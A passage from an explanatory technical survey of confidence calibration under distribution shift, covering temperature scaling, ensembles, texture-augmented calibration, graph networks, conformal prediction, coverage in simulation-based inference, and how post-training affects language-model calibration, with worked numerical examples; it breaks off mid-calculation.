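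*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, June 2026) still described temperature scaling as the most widely used correction for trained networks. The method's weakness is that T reflects accuracy on the held-out images. If fog leaves the scores in the example at 4, 2 and 0, but the three classes are now correct for 50, 30 and 20 images, the scaled confidence is still 68.2% while accuracy is 50%. The right temperature would be about 4.3, but finding it requires labelled foggy images.

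### Eighty distortions

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested their calibration on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They tested temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on clean images, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages the predictions of 128 variants of one network, each with random units switched off. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distortions.

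| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling is still better than no correction here, but it helps less when the shift is severe. On CIFAR-10 it removes 61% of the ECE at the median and 38% at the upper quartile. The ensemble does much better, especially on ImageNet. Larger ensembles of up to 50 networks improved the results, but five networks gave most of the gain.

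The ranking differs on some other kinds of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements, and simulated a shift by replacing some of the category labels with random ones. Temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's ECE was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's, although its Brier score was lower. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the best method was variational inference, a fast approximate Bayesian method that proved very hard to train on larger problems.

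Ensembles can also remain badly overconfident. They were the best method for classifying bacterial DNA when some of it came from classes outside the training set, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble loses confidence where its members disagree, just as the average of the sampled Bayesian networks did. Suppose that five networks each classify a blurred photograph with 90% confidence, but three choose "cat" and two choose "dog". If these are the only classes, the average probability of "cat" is

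(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 58%.

For any image, the ensemble's confidence is at most the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they choose different classes.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measure the disagreement by

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ),

where H is entropy, pₘ is the prediction of network m, and p̄ is the average prediction of all M networks. D equals the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to p̄, so it is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. For the blurred photograph it is 0.36 nats, more than half of the ensemble's total entropy of 0.68.

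Training pushes the members of an ensemble towards the same answers on the training images but leaves them free to differ on other images. They therefore tend to disagree more on corrupted images, where confidence most needs to fall. Averaging their predictions does not help if a corruption leads all the members to the same wrong answer.

### Underconfident ensembles

Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence even when its members are well calibrated. For example, suppose three networks on a two-class problem are always 80% confident and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. All three agree on 52% of the images, where their average confidence is 80%. On the other 48%, one network predicts the other class, and the average confidence is 60%. The ensemble is therefore 70.4% confident on average but right 89.6% of the time.

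A corruption might lower each network's accuracy to 60% without changing its confidence. The table compares the three-network average with the same average after temperature scaling, using a temperature (about 0.31) fitted to the average on clean images.

| | Clean images: confidence | Clean images: accuracy | Corrupted images: confidence | Corrupted images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each network | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
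| Average of three | 70.4% | 89.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Average, rescaled on clean images | 89.1% | 89.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% |

The ensemble's plain average is underconfident on clean images and almost perfectly calibrated on corrupted ones. Rescaling corrects the calibration on clean images but makes the ensemble overconfident on corrupted ones. These effects are smaller in practice because real networks share many of their errors.

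Researchers have found this underconfidence in real ensembles. Fredsgaard and Schmidt credit Wu and Gales (2021) with showing that an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) reported that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members, and recommended averaging the members' predictions before calibrating. Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran their own tests on data without a shift. Fitting a temperature to each of four CIFAR-10 networks improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fitting one shared temperature to the ensemble's prediction improved calibration on three of four tasks, though often only modestly, and could worsen it on the fourth, which was classifying molecules.

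They also found that an ensemble can be good even when its members are individually overconfident. Training usually stops when a network's loss on held-out data no longer improves. When they stopped training according to the ensemble's loss instead, the members trained for longer and were generally worse calibrated, but the ensemble had lower error and negative log-likelihood. The ensemble's ECE improved on three of the four tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth.

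Another objection is that an ensemble of ten has ten times as many parameters as one network, so a larger single network might do just as well. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a CIFAR-10 network. Under medium to strong distortion, the wider network was no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the parameters, so the test does not show whether a single network as large as the ensemble would match it. It is also unclear how much diversity an ensemble needs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt, citing Abe and others, note a debate over whether making the members deliberately different helps, especially when the networks are large.

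Approximate Bayesian methods are the other main option. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023), as cited in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2025), found that ensembling improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian method did. This agrees with the results for the near-exact Bayesian network on strongly corrupted images.

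### Natural shifts and changes to the training loss

Most of this evidence comes from artificial distortions. Roschewitz and colleagues instead trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts:

- mammograms from different scanners
- chest X-rays from a different collection
- photographs of the retina from other countries
- tissue slides from other hospitals
- photographs from wildlife cameras in new places
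- two sets of everyday photographs in which the mix of subtypes within each class changes
- drawings and paintings of objects that the classifier had learned from photographs

They combined five training losses with ten corrections applied after training. Four of the losses are meant to weaken the incentive, present in ordinary cross-entropy training, to grow more confident in answers that are already correct. Label smoothing replaces the target y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

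(1 − λ)y + λ/C,

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the target for the correct class is 95.5%, so going beyond that raises the loss. Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions directly, by subtracting α times the entropy of the prediction from the loss. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by

(1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.5 keeps an eighth of its loss and one at p = 0.9 keeps a thousandth, so the network gains almost nothing by becoming more certain of easy examples.

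Among networks with no correction after training, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were the best calibrated under shift. They had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On both sets of everyday photographs, their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither method alone was as consistent. The researchers used the same λ and α on every task because, in practice, nobody can tune them on shifted data before it arrives.

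With a correction applied after training, however, no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. A developer who can correct the outputs therefore has little reason to change the loss. The special losses are more useful when a later correction is not possible.

### Textures in the calibration set

The most effective correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out images, gave each photograph a target of equal probability for every class, and then fitted the temperature as usual. The method resembles outlier exposure but does not change the network.

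In the example with the scores 4, 2 and 0, suppose we add ten texture images to the 100 held-out images and they get the same scores. The fitted temperature rises from 1.89 to 2.15, and confidence falls from 68.2% to 64.6%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 18.2 percentage points to 14.6 on foggy images, where accuracy is 50%, but grows from 1.8 points to 5.4 on clean images, where accuracy is 70%.

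The textures improved calibration under shift for mammograms as well as everyday photographs, so they did not need to resemble the task. This may be because temperature scaling has only one parameter, T, and the textures can help only by raising it.

This simple method did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a more complex method that was designed for shifted data and gives each image its own temperature. Energy-based calibration already used texture images, and its earlier advantage seems to have come from them. The textures gave a statistically significant benefit, but the correction methods did not differ significantly when all of them had access to textures. Another specialised method, which adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from the training images, helped on mammograms, hurt on tissue slides with some correction methods, and made little difference on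 many tasks.

The best number of textures varied by task, but about 10% of the size of the held-out set was a good compromise for most of them. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data, sometimes substantially worse. Textures therefore make sense only for a developer who expects a shift.

### Pretrained networks and the order of averaging

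Classifiers built on large pretrained models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. Size does not explain this, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. One possible reason is that the pretraining data included images like the shifted ones. This is likely for drawings and paintings, which are common on the web, but less likely for mammograms.

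Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random combinations of three trained networks. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted data. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one after averaging. On familiar data, the order was reversed for five of the eight tasks. The invented three-network ensemble has the same pattern. Calibrating the members first leaves the average underconfident on clean images, and this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that the shift adds.

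The two groups' advice conflicts less than it seems to. Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend a shared temperature, which they tested on data without a shift, while Roschewitz and colleagues recommend separate temperatures for ensembles that will be used on shifted data.

Textures often made ensembles worse, even on shifted data, likely because averaging had already lowered confidence enough and the higher temperature lowered it too far. Ensembles of pretrained networks with an ordinary temperature fitted to each member gave the best overall results.

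### Satellite images under cloud

In August 2026, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reported a case in *Beyond Accuracy* in which the usual remedies hardly worked. They tested 16 networks that turn an image into features, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features, as is common in this field. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

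On clean images, mean accuracy was 84% and the ECE was below 0.04 for both kinds of pretraining. At the third of five cloud levels, accuracy fell to 34%. The ECE rose to 0.400 for networks pretrained on satellite images and to 0.241 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling left both slightly higher, at 0.403 and 0.251. The researchers had fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, where the classifiers were already close to calibrated, so there was little to correct.

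Ensembles helped only partially. For one network, averaging lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The five ensemble members were linear classifiers on the same features, so a cloud changed the inputs to all of them in the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence about deep ensembles in the usual sense, whose members are separately trained networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

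A network's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. At the third level of cloud, the two rankings of the 16 networks had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Rejecting the least confident answers had raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the benefit of rejecting the least certain 10% fell towards zero as the corruption grew stronger.

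Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage on clean images and was associated with more overconfidence under shift. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these networks' features change too little when images are corrupted, so the classifier's confidence barely changes even when the details it needs have disappeared. On a similarity scale where 1 means that corruption leaves the arrangement of the features intact, the networks pretrained on satellite images scored about 0.82 and those pretrained on photographs about 0.61. The evidence is correlational, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

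### Choosing a temperature without labels

Graph networks, which classify each point in a network using the features of its neighbours, are simple enough in some cases to calculate how far a temperature fitted on old data will be off. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studied a linear version with two classes. When the score difference between the classes is t, the network's confidence is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), but its accuracy on the new data is σ(κt). The correct temperature is therefore 1/κ. If the shift consists of extra noise in the features, this temperature is

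T = 1 + γ / (1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ),

where γ is the variance of the added noise relative to the original noise, h is the share of links that join points of the same class, and ρ measures how well the features separate the classes. T is always above 1, so added noise always makes this network overconfident.

A change in a graph's links can make a calibrated network overconfident or underconfident. Suppose ρ = 1 and the network is calibrated on a graph where 80% of the links join points of the same class. If that share falls to 60%, the network's answers at 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If the share rises to 90%, they are right 97% of the time.

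Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs. The table gives the ECE with no correction, with a temperature fitted on the original data, with one chosen by a method that needs no labels, and with one fitted on labelled data from the shifted graph.

| Graph | No correction | Original data | Without labels | Labelled shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
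| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The temperature fitted on the original data improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on roman-empire. The network on that graph was underconfident before the shift, so the fitted temperature probably sharpened its predictions, which added to the overconfidence caused by the noise.

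A single temperature fitted on labelled shifted data was enough on every graph, but finding it without labels is difficult. Bahi's method estimates accuracy on the new data from the network's confidence and from how often its answers change when the input changes slightly, then sets the temperature T so that mean confidence matches the estimate. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%. The method did worse than no correction on all five graphs. Since there is only one number to fit, labelling a modest sample of the new data is probably a better use of effort than trying to estimate accuracy without labels.

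Chakraborty and colleagues try to make the temperature adapt by itself. Their method gives each image x the temperature

T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b,

where q(x) is the share of held-out images with confidence no higher than that of x, and a and b are positive numbers fitted on the held-out images. Less confident answers get a higher temperature. If a corruption lowers the network's confidence, T rises automatically, and Chakraborty and colleagues report better calibration than other corrections on corrupted images. But an image that still gets very high confidence has a q near 1, so its temperature stays near b whether or not the answer is right. The method would therefore do little about the confident errors that Lehmann and colleagues found under cloud.

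### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible classes instead of a probability, and guarantees how often the list contains the correct one. For a 90% guarantee, one can take 999 held-out images and score each by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its correct class. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the list for a new image includes every class whose score is at or below it. If the new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the list contains that class with a probability of at least 90%, however badly calibrated the network is. This guarantee is an average over images, and the list can contain the correct class less often for a particular class or kind of image. Bahi notes that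 a version for graph networks, by Huang and others, also relies on exchangeability, which a distribution shift generally breaks. For example, with a threshold of 0.85, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. If fog pushes the correct class below 15% in four images out of ten, the lists contain it only 60% of the time. An overconfident network may still give most of its probability to one wrong class, which makes the list short even though it omits the correct class.

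## Neural estimators of scientific parameters that report too narrow a range

Scientists use neural networks to estimate quantities they cannot measure directly, such as the masses of two colliding black holes. A single best value is of little use without a range, so these networks output a probability density over the possible values. In *Averting A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found that every method they tested could report ranges that were too narrow, even though the test data came from the same simulator as the training data.

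### Learning a posterior from simulations

A simulator takes parameters θ, such as the infection and recovery rates of a disease, and produces an observation x, such as a map of who is infected. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood p(x | θ). To compute it, a scientist would have to add up every random path through the program that ends in x, which is usually impossible. Running the program is much easier, so simulation-based inference works from examples:

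1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to get x.
3. Repeat many times, and train a network q(θ | x) by maximum likelihood on the pairs.

In neural posterior estimation (NPE), the estimated posterior q is usually a normalizing flow. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, q converges to the exact posterior. With few simulations, the network can overfit by concentrating its density around the parameters in its training pairs, which raises the likelihood of those pairs but makes the ranges too narrow for new ones.

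### Expected coverage

A 95% credible region is the smallest region that contains 95% of the probability under the density q. Its expected coverage is the share of new simulations in which it contains the θ that produced x. The network is overconfident at this level if that share is below 95%. Hermans and colleagues call an estimator conservative if, at every credibility level, its expected coverage is at least that level.

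For example, suppose θ has a standard normal prior and the simulator adds standard normal noise. The exact posterior is a Gaussian centred at x/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so its 95% region extends 1.39 on either side of that centre. The table compares it with three other answers.

| Reported posterior | Coverage of the 95% region | Average log density at the true θ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95% | −1.07 |
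| Right centre, standard deviation 0.5 | 83% | −1.23 |
| Right centre, standard deviation 1 | 99.4% | −1.17 |
| The prior, whatever x is | 95% | −1.42 |

The last answer has perfect coverage but does not depend on the data, so researchers also report the log density. Like the ECE, coverage can hide errors that cancel out.

Once the coverage is known, a simple correction is to use the region that has the desired coverage, whatever its stated level. For the network with a standard deviation of 0.5, the stated 99.4% region contains the true value 95% of the time, so it can serve as the 95% region.

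An estimator that fails a calibration test can still be better than one that passes. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) trained several estimators on a simulator of a falling feather. For each of 1,000 simulated falls, Delaunoy ranked the true parameters among 100 draws from the estimated posterior. If the posterior is exact, all ranks should be equally likely. The test rejected NPE (p = 0.00003) but not neural ratio estimation (NRE), a method based on a classifier (p = 0.22). Yet NPE had the higher average log density, 1.55 against 0.90, so its posteriors were closer to the exact ones in KL divergence.

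### Seven algorithms and seven simulators

Hermans and colleagues tested seven algorithms. NPE and NRE are amortized, so one trained network handles any observation. The other five must be rerun for each observation. Three of them are sequential neural methods, which alternate between training and running new simulations at the parameters that currently look plausible. The other two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which keeps the parameters whose simulated output is close to the observation.

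The seven simulators covered an artificial problem, particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, gravitational waves, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. Budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, the researchers trained five networks of each amortized type and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations, at stated levels from 5% to 95%. For the non-amortized methods, they had to repeat the procedure for each of 300 observations. This averaged about 2,800 CPU days per method, compared with 200 for an amortized method, and was too computationally demanding for the two astronomy simulators.

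Every algorithm's coverage fell below the stated level on at least one simulator. Hermans and colleagues plot the shortfall as curves rather than as a single number, and its size varies with the simulator, algorithm and budget. The shortfall was generally largest with small budgets and with methods that treat one observation at a time, even though those methods are designed for small budgets. A large budget did not always remove it.

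A sequential method may make its own errors worse. If an early posterior wrongly excludes some parameters, the next round runs few simulations with them, so the method has little chance to correct the mistake. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) has a different weakness. It accepts simulations that only roughly match the observation, which can shift the posterior.

Averaging the densities from five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, and larger ensembles raised coverage further. Suppose that in the Gaussian example each network gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and its centre is off by an independent error of the same typical size. The 95% region then contains the true value 74% of the time for one network and roughly 90% of the time for five averaged networks. Coverage rises because the errors in the centres partly cancel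 and the disagreement between them widens the average density. It is still below 95% in this example, and the real ensembles could also remain overconfident. Training each network on a resampled dataset did not always help, possibly because each network then saw fewer distinct simulations.

### Why a narrow range does more harm

Hermans and colleagues prefer wide ranges, based on Karl Popper's view that science advances by ruling out false theories. A range that is too wide includes some wrong values that scientists can exclude later with better data, but one that is too narrow may lead them to exclude the true value and stop looking for it.

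*Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from dark matter research. A single parameter, the thermal relic mass, separates cold dark matter from warm. An overconfident estimate that favours cold dark matter could wrongly rule out the sterile neutrino, a widely studied candidate for warm dark matter.

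Ordinary measures of accuracy don't reflect this asymmetry. In one illustration, Hermans and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish samples of the true posterior from samples of an approximation. Its AUROC was 0.7 both for an approximation that was too wide and for one that was too narrow, so the two were equally good by this measure.

The argument is convincing for deciding which theories to reject, but it does not justify unlimited caution, because a range as wide as the prior excludes nothing that was plausible before the experiment. Delaunoy and colleagues accept that the right balance between reliability and precision depends on the application.

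### Balanced estimators

NRE trains a classifier d(θ, x) to distinguish genuine pairs, in which θ produced x, from pairs in which θ and x are unrelated. For the best possible classifier,

d / (1 − d) = p(θ | x) / p(θ).

A score of 0.9 therefore means that the posterior density at θ is nine times the prior density. If the classifier is overconfident, the posterior usually is too.

Delaunoy and colleagues call a classifier balanced if

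(average d on genuine pairs) + (average d on unrelated pairs) = 1.

The method adds a penalty, λ(sum − 1)², to the training loss, with λ = 100 by default. The best classifier is balanced, meaning its sum is 1, so the penalty does not prevent the network from learning the exact posterior.

To see why the penalty favours caution, suppose that θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the simulator outputs the true value of θ 80% of the time. The exact posterior then assigns 80% probability to whichever value the simulator outputs.

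| Posterior probability of the output value | Sum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the prior) | 1.000 | 0 |
| 65% | 1.023 | 0.05 |
| 80% (exact) | 1.000 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.915 | 0.72 |

Being 15 points too confident costs about 14 times as much as being 15 points too cautious.

Delaunoy and colleagues prove more generally that, for any balanced classifier with score d, the ratio of the best classifier's score to d averages at least 1 over genuine pairs. The same holds over unrelated pairs when each score is subtracted from 1. This suggests that balanced classifiers tend to be less confident than the best one, but it does not guarantee coverage, because errors on different observations can cancel in the average and training enforces the balance only approximately.

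In tests on six simulators, with budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, the balanced estimator was conservative in every case when averaged over five runs. Ordinary NRE was often overconfident, especially with small budgets. At small budgets, the balanced version had a lower log density, meaning less precise posteriors, but this difference disappeared as the budget grew.

The effect depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. With 1,024 simulations of particle collisions, the estimator changed from overconfident to conservative at a λ of about 25. At a λ of about 1,000 and above, its posterior began to collapse to the prior. The method's limits in problems with many parameters are unknown, because the credible regions were computed on a grid, which is impractical in high dimensions.

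Most applied scientists use NPE, so *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (2023) extends the penalty to it by treating the ratio of q to the prior as a classifier's output. Balanced NPE was conservative on most of five simulators, though it again lost some precision when trained on few simulations. The exception was Two Moons, an artificial problem whose posterior is two separate crescents, where every algorithm was overconfident with or without the penalty.

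### Very small budgets

Balancing is harder to enforce with very few simulations, so Delaunoy used Bayesian neural networks for this case. A standard Gaussian prior on the weights makes the average prediction miscalibrated even before training. Delaunoy instead fitted the weight prior so that the average prediction before training is close to the prior on θ, which has perfect coverage. The network then starts with a wide range and narrows it as simulations accumulate.

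On four benchmark simulators, these networks were conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. However, they were much less precise than other methods and could need a few orders of magnitude more simulations to match their log density. A cold posterior with T = 0.01 reduced this loss of precision but made the networks less conservative. In one example with few simulations, it excluded parameters that turned out to be plausible when more simulations were used, though it was still less overconfident than ordinary NPE.

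Delaunoy also tested the method on 44,100 cosmological simulations, which had taken more than 35 million CPU hours to generate, or about 800 each. The task was to use 24 numbers describing how galaxies cluster to infer the density of matter and how strongly it clumps. Delaunoy trained on up to 1,800 simulations and kept 200 for testing. When training data were scarce, a single network could be overconfident, while the Bayesian network at T = 0.01 was conservative and had a higher log density. With only 200 tests, a measured coverage of 95% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

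Scientists have been slow to adopt these methods. Delaunoy observed in 2024 that scientists now measure expected coverage in many applied papers, but that most who find overconfidence keep using the same algorithm.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of these coverage tests use simulated data, so they can reveal errors in the network but not a misspecified simulator. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) explains that NPE's training loss is an average over simulated observations, so it gives almost no weight to real observations unlike any of the simulated ones. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes inference on such data as out-of-distribution prediction.

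Even a perfect network can be overconfident on real data if the simulator is wrong. In the Gaussian example, suppose that a faulty instrument adds 3 to every real measurement and the simulator leaves this out. The 95% region of the exact posterior under the simulator then contains the true value in 95% of simulated cases but only 44% of real ones. Ensembles, balancing and Bayesian networks can widen the range somewhat, but they don't correct the shift in its centre.

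Screening for unfamiliar observations would help only partly. A check that rejects any x outside the range that holds 99% of simulated observations would flag 32% of the faulty measurements. If the prior on θ had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, coverage on real data would fall to 15%, but the check would flag only 1.3% of the measurements, barely more than the 1% it would flag if nothing were wrong. Screening can catch data that no plausible parameter would produce, but it misses errors that look like a change in a parameter, as this offset looks just like a larger θ.

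*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes three problems: a simulator with the wrong mechanism, a prior that gives too little probability to the right parameters, and observations outside the range of the training simulations. For example, a coastal flood simulator calibrated on historical storms may underrepresent extreme winds. In such cases, neural estimators can give biased or overconfident posteriors. According to the review, flow-based neural posterior estimation (NPE) is particularly vulnerable.

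Cannon and others (2022), cited by Delaunoy, found in experiments that misspecified simulators led to overconfident posteriors and that ensembles could reduce the problem. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method for finding weights where small changes barely affect the loss, also helped.

### Adapting to the real data

Some methods try to account for the difference between simulations and reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns a model of the error and reports better-calibrated posteriors on misspecified benchmark tasks. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) gives more weight to simulations close to the real observation and combines this with a robust form of neural posterior estimation. The combination improved accuracy and calibration on two synthetic problems and one real one.

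Another approach is to widen the range of simulations. If the prior on θ is uniform between −1 and 1, an ordinary network never trains on parameters just outside that interval. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) adds tails to the training distribution, with a width of 0.2 in this example, and uses weights to keep the original prior as the target. The network then trains on more observations like those near the edges of the prior, but this cannot supply observations the simulator cannot produce.

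*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tests a correction on real measurements of a radio channel, using a four-parameter simulator known to be misspecified. One network compresses the data (100 series of 801 values each) into a short summary, and another turns the summary into a posterior. The correction refines this posterior with a form of approximate Bayesian computation, running new simulations and comparing their summaries with that of the real data. It markedly improved the match between predicted and observed signals, which suggests that the summary network was more reliable on unfamiliar data than the posterior network.

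Parameters can give a better match and still be wrong. In the example with the wide prior, a simulator with θ too high by 3 reproduces the faulty measurements perfectly. To discover the offset, the scientist would need some cases where θ is known from another source.

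## Language models before and after post-training, and on unfamiliar questions

Language models are also first trained by maximum likelihood, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Base models are often well calibrated on questions that resemble their training text, while post-trained models answer more questions correctly but are often overconfident.

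### Three measures of confidence

A language model's confidence can be measured in at least three ways, whereas an image classifier has one obvious measure. The first is the probability the model gives to an answer token, such as 80% for "B" on a multiple-choice question. The second is the confidence the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". The third is how often its answers agree in meaning when the same question is repeated. If the model is asked for the capital of France 50 times and 35 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the agreement is 70%.

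Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026) warn that these measures are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, exam questions with proposed answers. The ECE was 0.043 when they asked whether an answer was correct and used the probability of the token "true", but 0.521 when they asked for a percentage. A model generates such a percentage as ordinary text, and little in pretraining ties the number to the model's accuracy.

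Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text, because the probability of a single answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem but requires many answers to each question.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why pretraining favours calibration. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose they hold 70% of the model's total probability but make up only 60% of real text. Now multiply the probability of each of them by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the average loss changes with s at the rate

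(model's share) − (actual share) = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

Lowering s slightly therefore reduces the loss, which keeps falling as s decreases until the model's share is also 60%, at an s of about 0.64. If a network can represent this adjustment, training should already have made it. The guarantee is weaker than a low ECE, because it covers only one threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also satisfy it.

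*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the meaning of answers. Suppose that for each question in some set, 70% of a model's sampled answers agree in meaning, but this majority answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of the majority answer would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. They assume without proof that pretraining finds all such easy improvements.

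The reweighting is easy only if the network can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers to the question will be distributed. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities of the first token.

This argument concerns the loss on new text. Image classifiers minimise the same kind of loss, but they go through the same images hundreds of times, and their probabilities overfit. A language model usually sees most of its training text only a few times, so its training loss is a better guide to its loss on new text. The new text must still resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each of their test sets is similar to a reasonably large part of the pretraining data.

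They tested the theory in over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each maths or trivia question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated. The tests included SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so difficulty alone does not make a base model overconfident.

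Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. The three-network ensemble of image classifiers was underconfident for the same reason. This result is consistent with the theory, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated.

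A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. But any one sample states a single date, with no more hedging than a fact that appears often in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate of a calibrated base model should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

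### Why rewarding correct answers favours guessing

GPT-4 is the best-known example of how post-training affects calibration. In 2023, OpenAI published histograms of the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint them. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the post-trained ones. Using the post-trained models in the usual chat format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Gemma 3 4B was the worst case, with its ECE rising from 0.062 to 0.421.

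A small example shows how a reward for correct answers can cause this. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true chances of each being right. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

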